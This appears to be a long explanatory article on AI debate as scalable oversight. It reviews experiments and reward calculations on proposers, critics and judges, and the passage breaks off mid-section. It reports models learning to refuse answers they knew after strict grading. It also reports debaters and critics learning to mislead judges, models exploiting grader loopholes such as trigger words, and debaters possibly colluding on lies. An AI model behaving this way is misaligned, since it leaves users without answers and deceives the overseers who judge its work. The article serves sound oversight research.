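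In a 2024 result that fits this pattern, Gemini Pro 1.5 was less accurate on closed questions after judging a debate between copies of itself than when it answered without help. The comparison is loose because those debaters were assigned their answers, and Elasky and colleagues warn that their test doesn't carry over neatly to debates with assigned answers.

The evidence for the two conditions is limited. It comes from only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the data can't show whether both are necessary. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. An earlier study by Elasky and Nakasako used smaller models and found little benefit from a critic. When GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini's puzzle solutions, it was right 78% of the time with consultancy and 73% with debate. Debate did better, by 80% to 75%, only when each speaker wrote four speeches and used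 the best one.

Later speeches also changed few verdicts. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Because the gain barely depended on later replies, it is weak evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and better evidence that a second opinion helps. Elasky and colleagues suggest that one solution and one critique may be enough for labelling answers, but that later speeches could still matter in training.

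### The baseline matters in mathematics

The June version of the post adds three pairings on mathematics. Debate beat consultancy significantly in two of them, bringing the total to five of eight. But consultancy was a poor baseline in mathematics, because the consultant's speeches misled the judge.

| Mathematics: debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
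| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

The gpt-oss judge scored 6 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but did just as well when it saw only the solution. The smallest judge did better without any arguments. Debate clearly beat the solution-only baseline in only four of the eight pairings, and only one of those four is in mathematics. Elasky and colleagues say their reading of the transcripts pointed to the same problem in the weaker pairings, where consultancy led judges to agree with wrong solutions far more often than debate did.

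Mathematics may be a hard subject for a critic because a wrong step doesn't always mean a wrong answer. In pilot debates, models often reached the correct final answer through illogical reasoning. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, and the models still did this. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so a critic could find a flaw in the reasoning and still be wrong to reject the solution. The researchers now want to try mathematics graded step by step, where each objection would bear on the verdict.

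### Is it still a debate if the critic may agree?

Julian Michael, who had argued for randomly assigned answers against Roger in 2024, replied to the post, saying this "doesn't sound like adversarial debate" and was more like a "scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help. He accepted that open consultancy is in some ways a more realistic baseline, but thought scalable oversight research should test the case where the models work against each other.

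Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate wasn't adversarial. They described a reward scheme that might make this kind of debate work in training. If the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, both lose if they're wrong and get nothing otherwise. The researchers plan to train models with both this scheme and the usual one, in which a debater can win only if the other loses.

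The objection matters most for a model that might want to mislead its supervisor. In these experiments the critic presumably tried to be right, as its developer had trained it to, so the results show that a judge can benefit from a second opinion given in good faith. A critic that also wanted to deceive the judge could agree with the proposer. An opponent that must object can't do that, though it could argue badly on purpose. The penalty for agreeing on a wrong answer would help only if the judge noticed the mistake on its own.

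The critic might also miss mistakes without intending to deceive. Every critic came from the same model family as its judge, and a commenter on the post suggested that the two might share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues thought this likely and said they would test pairs from different families.

Michael also questioned the scoring. F1 combines two things about a class of answers, such as the right ones. Precision is the share of the judge's "right" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. If P is precision and R is recall, then

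F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. Michael was concerned that it favors balanced verdicts. A judge who guesses at random scores higher by saying "right" half the time than by saying it 90% of the time. Consultancy makes judges say "right" more often, so debate could have scored better without making the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

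Elasky and colleagues checked this for the larger Qwen pair on code. They calculated the scores of random judges who said "right" as often as the real judges did, 79% of the time in debate and 86% in consultancy. The random judges scored 49.8 in debate and 48.7 in consultancy, a difference of about one point, while the real judges gained 14 points.

They also reported balanced accuracy, which is (a + b)/2. Debate raised it by 14.3 points for the larger Qwen pair, 14.0 for Gemini and 13.1 for Opus. Plain accuracy rose less, by 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points, because it depends on how often the proposer is right. These answers address Michael's worry about the scoring, but not the one about adversarial models.

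Random assignment also measures balanced accuracy. Researchers can therefore let a model choose its own answers and still measure the judge as if right and wrong answers were equally common, without telling the model to defend anything it thinks is false. The measurement then covers the mistakes the model really makes, though there may be few of them. The proposer in the Opus pair was right on 61% of 119 puzzles, so the estimate of b rests on about 47 wrong answers.

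## What happens when both debaters want to give the same answer?

Two debaters who can choose any answer will often choose the same one, because they are usually copies of one model and know the same things. If each copy were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions. Real copies agree more often than that, because they tend to get the same questions wrong.

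Because the 2018 game always has one winner, the judge then has little to go on but wording or layout.

Irving and colleagues hoped training would lead both debaters to agree on the right answer. Once it has, a debate without disagreement does no harm, since the user needs only the answer. But it is unclear whether a model can reach that point if the debaters have little to disagree about in most of its training debates.

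Suppose a right answer beats a wrong one in 70% of debates, and the judge picks at random when the answers match. If the model gives the wrong answer 98% of the time, a copy that gives the right one wins 69.6% of its debates, and a copy that gives the wrong one wins 49.6%. If the model gives the right answer 98% of the time, the right copy wins 50.4% and the wrong copy wins 30.4%. Being right adds 20 points in both cases, so agreement doesn't remove the reward for truth. But only about 4% of these debates set a right answer against a wrong one, and the rest reward whatever the judge happens to like about the wording. Debate also can't reward the right answer if the model never gives it.

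### Debating only the disagreements

The simplest remedy is to skip any question on which the debaters agree. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) did this with pairs of different models answering questions about images. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but the more accurate models disagreed with each other less, so this approach leaves fewer questions to debate as models improve.

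*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) does something similar with a single model. It samples several answers to each question, grades them against an answer key, and drops the question if every answer would earn the same reward. This removes both the questions the model always gets right and those it always gets wrong. When there is no answer key, the questions it always gets wrong most need a supervisor, but a filter based on agreement would never send them to the judge.

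Another option is to manufacture the disagreement. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), one model plays two roles in separate contexts. One role objects to an answer, and the other must rule on the objection before it gives a final answer. Training updates only the answering role. This method also needs an answer key to score both the ruling and the answer.

### Making the opponent say something different

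Open debate forces the opponent to take the other answer, which makes the judge get some verdicts wrong that it would otherwise get right. It also requires the two answers to be clearly different. On an open-ended question, someone has to decide whether "lower" and "4% lower" count as different answers. A rule that pushed the debaters' answers apart without favouring either debater would probably move both away from the best answer, so one debater has to choose first.

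Julian Michael suggests that the model defend its best answer against the next most likely one, which makes the contest less arbitrary. If a well-calibrated model gives 60% to one answer and 30% to another, the debate includes the right answer 90% of the time. But if it gives them 98% and 1%, the opponent has to defend an answer the model considers almost certainly false, which is close to being assigned a position.

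Making one debater a critic avoids the problem because a critic needs no answer of its own. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives this arrangement some theoretical support: if both debaters know the rule that decides the debate, and that rule verifies the truth, the proposer does best by giving the true answer with arguments that nobody can refute. But real judges can fall for bad objections, and objecting is easy for a critic that never has to defend an alternative. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic won almost every debate until the researchers limited its word count.

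### Letting them agree

Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that judges might do better if both debaters could choose the same answer, but it is hard to decide how to reward agreement. Rewarding both debaters for being honest would end the zero-sum game. Irving and colleagues warn that the debaters could then collude on a consistent set of lies, because nobody can define honesty in advance for the judge to check.

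If agreement counts as a draw and scores 0, an opponent that expects to lose can copy the proposer's answer to avoid the loss. If agreement counts as a defeat, an opponent trained to win has no reason to concede. A penalty between the two leaves some of both problems. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a concession −0.5. An opponent then gains by conceding only if its chance of winning is below 25%. Since winning means persuading the judge, it will still attack a correct answer if the judge is easy to fool.

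*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest with cooperation. The models identify where they disagree, examine the evidence, and either reach a consensus or isolate the one point that divides them. Weaker models judged correctly 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. Like a critic's agreement, this cooperation depends on both models trying to find the truth.

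### The 2018 pixel game

It matters when a debater commits to its answer, as well as which answers it may choose. Irving and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the digit and took turns revealing one lit pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six. The judge decided from those pixels alone. The players couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones.

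The judge was a small image classifier that the researchers had trained on random pixels and then left unchanged. The players were search programs that had full access to the judge and tried thousands of continuations before each move. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one.

In one version, the liar named a wrong digit before the game began, and the judge compared only the two named digits. In the other, the liar did not name a digit and won if the judge preferred any of the nine wrong ones.

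| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest player wins, liar uncommitted | Honest player wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit added 25.5 points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. An uncommitted liar can change its answer as the pixels appear, so the honest player has to rule out nine digits with the same few pixels. Against a committed liar, the honest player can use them all to show the difference between, for example, a 7 and a 1. The liar could still use whichever lie worked best, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if it won any of them.

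Commitment also made the order of play less important. With four pixels, the honest player won 51.0% of games against an uncommitted liar when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. Against a committed liar, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%.

The uncommitted liar is like a critic with no answer of its own, since it wins if the judge believes anything but the truth. For a fixed judge, this is evidence that an opponent should have to name an alternative. Most of the lies that still worked involved the digits 8 and 9. The players could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest player couldn't show that a 5 was not an 8 by pointing to the dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

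The same-answer problem could not arise in this experiment because the researchers chose which player would lie. They reasoned that if an honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy and a trained player would adopt it. But then both players would be honest, and the experiment didn't include a game between two honest players.

### Three ways to score the opponent

In August 2026, researchers posted a new version of the pixel game on LessWrong, an online forum, in which the proposer chooses its answer. They divided each image into 36 cells, and the judge saw four of them. The images were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and photographs of objects and animals, and each set also had an altered version with the simplest statistical clues removed. As in 2018, the players were search programs. The proposer named whichever class would score best with the judge, so it was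 right only when the correct class scored best.

The researchers compared three scoring rules. Under the critic-only rule, the proposer's payoff is the score the judge gives its class, and the opponent only tries to lower that score. Such easy criticism can make a judge too doubtful of right answers.

Under the symmetric rule, the proposer names a class, then the opponent names one, and only then do they reveal cells. The proposer's payoff is the judge's score for the proposer's class minus its score for the opponent's. Suppose the image is a 7 and the proposer says so. If the opponent says 1 and the judge ends at 60% for 7 and 30% for 1, the opponent loses by 0.3. If the opponent also says 7, the payoff is zero whichever cells the players reveal. Copying is therefore the opponent's best move against any strong answer, and afterwards neither player has a reason to show the judge anything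 useful.

The researchers themselves proposed letting the opponent name its class last, after seeing all four cells. The opponent then picks whichever class the judge favours. If that is still 7, the payoff is zero, but if the judge gives 7 a 30% probability and 1 a 50% probability, the opponent picks 1 and wins by 0.2. The proposer therefore has to reveal cells that keep 7 the judge's favourite, and the opponent has a reason to reveal cells that make the judge favour another class.

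These experiments trained the judge as well. At each step, the players made the best moves they could find against the current judge, and the researchers then adjusted the judge towards the true class. The table gives the results for digits when the proposer revealed two cells and the opponent then revealed two, or when a consultant revealed all four. Answer accuracy, which the researchers call selection accuracy, is how often the proposer named the true digit.

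| Method | Named classes hidden from judge: judge accuracy | Answer accuracy | Named classes shown to judge: judge accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | Not reported | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Critic only | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| Symmetric | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Opponent names its class last | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

With the classes hidden, the symmetric rule failed as predicted. The judge was right slightly less often than a judge that sees four random cells, which is right 60.6% of the time, because the players were in effect showing it random cells. But the proposer named the right digit 93.8% of the time, more often than under the other two debate rules. The threat of a stronger rival seems to have been enough to keep the proposer's answers mostly right, even though the debate did not help the judge.

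When the judge could see the named classes, the choice of rule hardly mattered. The judge learned to nearly always accept the proposer's class and to penalise false claims just enough to make them unprofitable. It also made little use of the debate. The researchers trained other judges on the same cells without telling them which player had revealed each one. Without that information, the critic-only judge did five points worse when the classes were hidden, but no worse when they were shown.

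### Did debate beat consultancy?

Once the researchers had trained the judges, no form of debate clearly beat consultancy. The largest gain in the main runs was 0.8 points of answer accuracy, for the symmetric rule on the altered clothing pictures. In a smaller run on photographs, debate scored 46.0% and consultancy 44.9%, which was not a significant difference. Debates in which the players alternated single cells did worse than two-turn debates almost everywhere, and the researchers found no clear explanation.

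Debate did far better with a fixed judge trained on random cells, like the one in 2018. In debate under the critic-only rule, the proposer answered correctly about 73% of the time on the altered clothing pictures, compared with 50.6% for the consultant. Debate also led on the other five sets of images, by at least 4.8 points. But averaging the judge's predictions over every possible set of four cells, with no players, gave 72.5% accuracy on the same clothing pictures. The opponent seems to have stopped the proposer from finding the rare cells that fool the judge, without adding much information.

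The two experiments take opposite views on whether to train the judge. Irving and colleagues thought that training the judge together with the players would be a particularly bad test, because it requires knowing the true answers, and debate is meant to work without them. The 2026 researchers accept that their trained judge is unrealistic. They trained it because the theory assumes a judge limited only by its computing power, and a judge that misreads evidence chosen by an adversary is also limited by its training. Their result is evidence against a general advantage for two-sided argument, but it comes from a game where the players make no arguments and the opponent controls half of the evidence.

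They still recommend letting both debaters give the same answer, with the opponent committing last. Their results give this rule little support. On digits, the rule was less than a point ahead of critic-only when the judge could see the classes and more than four points behind when it couldn't. The argument for the rule is practical, since nobody can reliably tell whether two open-ended answers differ.

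In a fourth set of runs, the judge learned only to say whether the proposer's class was correct, and in ten of thirteen runs the proposer's accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance. This is probably because once the proposer is usually wrong, the judge can reach a low error by rejecting everything, and the proposer then gains nothing by being right. Most proposer-critic experiments with language models also ask the judge whether the proposer is correct, but their judges are usually fixed and so can't learn to reject everything.

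### An opponent who gives probabilities

An opponent could also say how likely the proposer's answer is to be right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds a protocol on this idea. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so he loses only a little by agreeing with her.

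Suppose the true answer is yes and Bob says 30%. Alice says 30% is too low and breaks the question into subclaims that would settle it. Bob then gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply a 90% chance of yes, Bob has contradicted himself, and Alice's reward is proportional to the 60-point gap. If they still imply 30%, Bob must have underrated some true subclaim, so Alice picks the one he has most wrong and the debate moves to that one. In the last round, the judge checks a small claim directly.

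The stakes grow every round, so Bob can't gain by delaying his correction. If they quadruple each round for four rounds, he loses 1/256 of the last round's stake by agreeing at the start. When Alice is right and can support her answer, Bob's best strategy is to agree with her. When she is wrong, he can keep her expected reward close to zero.

The protocol's main purpose is to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which a debater hides a flaw that neither side can find. Alice might claim that a huge number is prime and that none of ten ranges contains a factor. A quick test can show both debaters that the number isn't prime, but finding the factor may be infeasible. In the 2018 prime-counting example, Bob could always point to the false part because the theory assumed he had unlimited computing power, but a realistic Bob would have to guess. Under this protocol, he can say that each range is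 90% likely to be free of factors and that at least one certainly contains a factor. If only one does, Alice will probably pick a range that doesn't, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by just ten percentage points.

The proof requires a stable argument, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. A majority of studies finding that a drug works can survive a few bad studies, while a mathematical proof can fail at a single step. If Alice can offer only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even when her answer is right. The guarantee also covers only average rewards in training, not each verdict. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability.

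### What happened when researchers trained it

Guan and Hou (2026) tested the protocol at small scale in *When Debate Fails*, presented at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model, and debated questions about the long stories in QuALITY. More capable models checked the final subclaims. Guan and Hou updated the estimator on its errors at every step and the prover at every fifth step, because the theory requires the estimator to respond well to whatever the prover is currently doing.

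Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's behaviour barely changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement either, although the largest trained for four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

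Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural and conclude that the incentives in the theory don't automatically become something a model can learn by gradual updates, but their evidence is too weak to establish this. They list small models, shallow debates and noisy checking as limitations. Their prover also got about 20 updates in 100 steps and hardly changed, so it didn't have a fair chance to find a good strategy. They trained the estimator directly on the checkers' verdicts instead of on the protocol's zero-sum reward. The answer under debate came from an untrained model or the list of options, so the trial didn't test whether a prover would learn to choose the right answer.

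## What does debate training reward when answers are assigned, and when they are chosen?

The prover in Guan and Hou's trial defended answers it hadn't chosen, so training could improve its arguments but couldn't teach it which answer to give. The main debate training experiments before 2025 had the same limit.

Suppose every question has one true answer and one false answer. Two copies of a model each defend one, and the judge picks the true answer with probability v. The winner earns 1 and the loser earns 0.

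### When a coin toss assigns the answers

Half the time a debater gets the true answer and wins with probability v. The other half it gets the false answer and wins with probability 1 − v. Its expected reward is

½·v + ½·(1 − v) = ½

however good the judge is. True answers may win far more often than false ones, but the model can't act on that, because the coin picks the answer. All that training can reinforce is what the model says in the debate, so the model learns to argue better for whatever answer it gets. If it finds a more convincing case for a falsehood, training reinforces that case just as it would a more convincing case for the truth.

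The average reward never changes, so it also can't show whether the debaters are improving. Kenton and colleagues faced a similar problem in their 2026 experiment. Their proposer earns r and their critic earns 1 − r, so a steady win rate could hide changes on both sides. To check for this, they matched proposers against critics saved slightly earlier or later in training. The proposer seemed to improve for about the first 40% of the run and the critic for about the first quarter.

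### When the model chooses its answer

In open debate, the protagonist states the true answer with probability p, and the opponent has to defend the other one. The protagonist's expected reward is

p·v + (1 − p)(1 − v)

which rises from 1 − v when it is always wrong to v when it is always right. The slope in p is 2v − 1. If v is 0.7, a model that becomes right 10 percentage points more often earns 0.04 more per debate. If v is 0.5, the answer makes no difference to the reward. Below 0.5, the model earns more by being wrong, so training pushes it towards false answers.

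Research on training with unreliable graders has found the same condition. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a grader that sometimes rejects right solutions and accepts wrong ones, and found that the direction of learning depends only on whether it accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. They then trained a small model to write Python programs while corrupting the grader's verdicts by known amounts. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when the grader still accepted right solutions more often, and fell when it accepted wrong ones more often. A smaller gap in favour of right solutions slowed learning without changing its direction.

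Even when a model can choose its answer, it practises arguing for false ones in self-play, because every open debate has one debater defending the false answer and the model plays both debaters.

### A judge who is usually right can still teach wrong answers

Suppose the judge picks the true answer in 70% of debates on four-fifths of the questions but in only 40% on the other fifth, perhaps because the truth there is counterintuitive.

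| Share of questions | v | Reward for the right answer | Reward for the wrong answer | What the model learns to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | The right answer |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | The wrong answer |

The judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64%. With enough training, the model settles into answering 80% of questions correctly and is consistently wrong on the other 20%.

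This can be worse than no training. If the model was initially right on 95% of the first group and 70% of the second, it was right 90% of the time overall, and training lowers that to 80%. Its average reward as protagonist rises from about 0.64 to 0.68, and judge accuracy stays at 64% because every debate is still between the true answer and the false one. Someone tracking only reward and judge accuracy would therefore miss the decline.

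The result depends on the model being able to tell the two groups apart. Otherwise it could learn only one habit for all questions, and telling the truth would win more often because the judge picks the truth 64% of the time overall. Roger's judge who reads only Spanish keeps the model honest in the same way, as long as the model doesn't know the judge's weakness.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested which of a grader's mistakes a model learns. In 814 training runs with a grader but no debate, small models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time.

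One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave in training about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it could name before training, none of which were among its training questions. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so it could still produce the answers but had learned not to give them. Changing the judge's verdicts on those twelve training answers by hand was enough to produce or remove most of the effect.

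The model also went further than its judge, refusing most of the former capitals that the judge would have accepted. Similarly, in the example above, a judge who is wrong 60% of the time produces a model that is wrong nearly all the time.

Mistakes with no visible pattern didn't spread to new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. Models trained with it learned to give the wrong answers it had accepted on training questions, but on new questions it accepted their wrong answers at the chance rate. So a judge's scattered errors should do little harm to a model's answers on new questions, while a weakness on a recognisable kind of question can ruin the model's answers across that whole category. Three other judges from different developers taught the same refusals, and so did a majority vote of five, because the judges had the same doubts. The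 trained models were all small, though, and they had no opponent to expose the judges' weak spots.

### The same calculation with a critic

When a critic disputes the proposer's solution, the judge accepts a right solution with probability a and rejects a wrong one with probability b. A right solution earns a on average and a wrong one earns 1 − b, so the proposer's expected reward is

p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

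and its slope in p is a + b − 1. The reward favours right solutions only if a + b is greater than 1.

A critic can therefore win too often. If it wins every debate, as the critic nearly did in Kenton and colleagues' early runs, then a is 0, b is 1, and the slope is zero, so the proposer gets the same reward whether it is right or wrong.

Kenton and colleagues measured their judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely the verdicts track the truth. It contains the same slope. If q is the share of solutions the judge accepts, then

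MCC = (a + b − 1) × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

so the two always have the same sign. The researchers treat a falling MCC as the mark of reward hacking.

Assigning answers at random also measures this slope. Judge accuracy is then (a + b)/2, which is ½ plus half the slope, so 75% accuracy means an average slope of 0.5. An experiment with assigned answers can therefore predict, on average, how strongly training with chosen answers would reward the truth. But the slope can be negative on some questions even when the average is positive.

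| Questions | a | b | Slope | Accuracy with assigned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of them | 90% | 60% | 0.5 | 75% |
| The other 20% | 60% | 20% | −0.2 | 40% |
| All | 84% | 52% | 0.36 | 68% |

A score of 68% looks encouraging, yet a model trained against this judge would learn to be wrong on a fifth of the questions.

Estimating a and b from answers the model chose itself can also mislead. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The judge accepts 90% of solutions to the easy questions and 30% of solutions to the hard ones, whether they are right or wrong, so the slope is zero for both kinds. If the model is right on 95% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, the judge accepts 80% of its right solutions and rejects 66% of its wrong ones. The slope then appears to be 0.46, because most of the right solutions come from easy questions and most of the wrong ones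 from hard questions. Random assignment avoids this error because each question supplies right and wrong answers equally often. Elasky and colleagues computed balanced accuracy from their proposers' own solutions, so their results could contain some of this error.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The algebra treats v, the probability that the judge is right, as fixed, but training changes the debaters and so may change v. How much this matters depends on the kind of error the judge makes. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short programming problems. Each time a problem came up, they decided at random whether to reverse all the verdicts on it. Reversing a share e of the verdicts multiplies the average learning signal by 1 − 2e, which equals 2v − 1 when v = 1 − e.

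Reversing up to 20% of the verdicts lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's performance by at most about one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, though the uncertainty is large enough that the real losses could be several points. At 40% and above, performance fell substantially. Training with a judge that is right 70% of the time might therefore work almost as well as training with a perfect one, provided the judge's errors are random.

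A model can learn to trigger a grader's errors if they follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a grader that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it, mostly kept doing the sums properly, and stopped improving too soon. When it was "python", they wrote what looked like code followed by a made-up output, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Few wrong answers contain such a word before training, so the grader's initial error rate can be very low even if the model later learns to exploit the grader.

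The debaters also have to be equally skilled. In general, the slope is the difference between how often a debater wins with the true answer and how often it wins with the false one. A debater that wins 99% of the time with the true answer and 97% with the false one gains only 0.02 in win probability by being right. Self-play keeps debaters' skills similar, though a model can still be better in one role than the other.

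Finally, the model has to try the right answer sometimes. For a model that picks between two answers, the push from training is proportional to (2v − 1) × p(1 − p). It is strongest when the model gives each answer half the time and disappears as p approaches 0. Rad and colleagues likewise conclude that, with their grader, training has nothing to reinforce if a model never produces a right solution to a problem.

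Brown, Kirch and colleagues showed in 2026 that a critic trained to accept false claims can be slow to recover. They first trained a critic to accept false health claims that it had the knowledge to reject, which left it catching 8% of them. They then rewarded it for correct verdicts, using judges that differed only in how often they penalised it for accepting a false health claim. Rejecting these claims earned more reward on average under every judge. Even with a judge that always penalised the mistake, the critic had reached only about 74% when training ended, though it was still improving. A critic that had not been trained to accept false claims had levelled off at around 90% much earlier. The first critic was further behind when the judge penalised the mistake less often.

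The calculation also leaves out questions where both answers are wrong. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said it isn't clear how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that pushes a model in the right direction. An open-ended question can have many wrong answers, so both answers could often be wrong early in training.

### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

Researchers first trained language models to debate with assigned answers. In a late 2023 update, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic described training a version of Claude 2 to debate questions from QuALITY. Only the debater could read the story. The model wrote an argument for each of a question's two answers, and the judge read both. Neither argument replied to the other, because earlier models had struggled to engage with an opponent over several rounds. As in Khan and colleagues' experiments, a program checked the quotations.

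The winning argument earned the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the losing argument earned the negative of that gap. Every question gave the model practice at defending both a true answer and a false one, and the reward did not depend on which answer the model would have chosen.

Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers to the training questions. Before this, the debater had learned to open its arguments for wrong answers by conceding that the right answer might look correct "at first glance", and the judge favored this. Training the judge alongside the debater stopped the tactic from working.

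On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%, although it had the same training questions. The debaters also improved, with later versions winning more debates.

But the improvement in accuracy came from training the judge. Although training made the debaters more persuasive, stronger debaters didn't clearly make any given version of the judge more accurate. Accuracy fell sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other, though less so after the judge had trained.

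### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Arnesen and colleagues used the same kind of question in 2024 but kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that had agreed with lone consultants 72% of the time before they trained it to imitate human verdicts.

The researchers first trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates. The model then debated copies of itself over two turns. Each time a copy had to speak, it wrote two versions of its speech for the same answer, and the debate continued separately from each. The value of a speech was the judge's average confidence in that answer at the end of the debates that contained it. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the speech with the higher value in each pair.

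Each training round added 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions, three for each of a question's two answers. Half of the pairs, 3,756, trained the model to argue better for a wrong answer. Both speeches in a pair defended the same answer, so the training never compared a speech for the right answer with one for the wrong answer.

The training made the debater more persuasive, raising its win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge also became 4 percentage points more accurate, even though the debater never trained on the correct answers. This gain in accuracy raises the slope 2v − 1 in the calculation above by 0.08. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, and their win rate rose from 36% to 50%, but their training did not make the judge more accurate.

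Debaters quoted 96% more words after training than before. Trained consultants quoted fewer, though the drop was barely significant, and in their second speech they mostly repeated quotations from the first. The debaters' gains also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge they hadn't trained against, much better than the consultants' gains did. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned what worked on the particular judge they trained against.

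One-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, were as useful to the judge as two-turn debates, so the opponent's replies didn't explain the debaters' gains. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that superficial tricks work less well when the judge sees both cases side by side during training.

To estimate how hard each question was, the researchers asked the model, before its self-play training, which answer it would rather defend. It picked the correct answer 66% of the time. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over versions of the debater or consultant from different stages of training. Ensembled consultancy uses the same pair of one-sided cases as double consultancy, but the judge scores each case separately and the researchers average the results.

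| Method | All questions | Questions where the model picked the right answer | Questions where it picked the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

The last column matters most for training a model to choose its own answer. On questions where the model preferred the wrong answer, the judge still picked the right one in 65.7% of debates. If the model had chosen its answers and earned 1 for winning and 0 for losing, switching to the right answer on these questions would have raised its reward by 0.31 on average. With a lone consultant, the same switch would have raised it by only 0.13. So rewarding the model for winning debates could have corrected many of its mistakes. On some of these questions, though, v was probably below one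 half, and the reward would have reinforced the mistake.

The experiment couldn't show whether any of this would happen. The researchers asked for the model's choice before self-play, used it only to sort the questions, and never rewarded it, so the 66% doesn't show whether learning to debate changed what the model would answer. Michael, who worked on the study, said in his talk that researchers had shown debate could make the supervisor more accurate, but that the remaining goal was to train the models to be more accurate.

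## Does training with self-chosen answers make the answers more truthful?

Several groups pursued that goal in 2026. In their experiments, a proposer writes its own solution to a problem, a critic attacks it, and the researchers count how often the solutions are right. In mathematics, training with a critic seems to make a model's answers somewhat more accurate than training with a judge alone. But training also taught the critics to mislead their judges, and the evidence so far comes only from problems with checkable answers.

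Elasky and colleagues tried debates between two proposers instead of a proposer and a critic, but gave up early because debaters have no reason to engage with each other when the judge scores them only on their own answers.

### The answers got better while the judge got worse

In work that Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B to play both proposer and critic on the harder questions in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that was not trained further. In the short debates, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In the long debates, the proposer then answered the critique and the critic replied again.

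For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts with no critic, and another on the answer key. All the proposers became more accurate on new questions, and the accuracy of both debate versions ended up between that of the lone proposer and the one trained on the answer key. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the results were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly before training.

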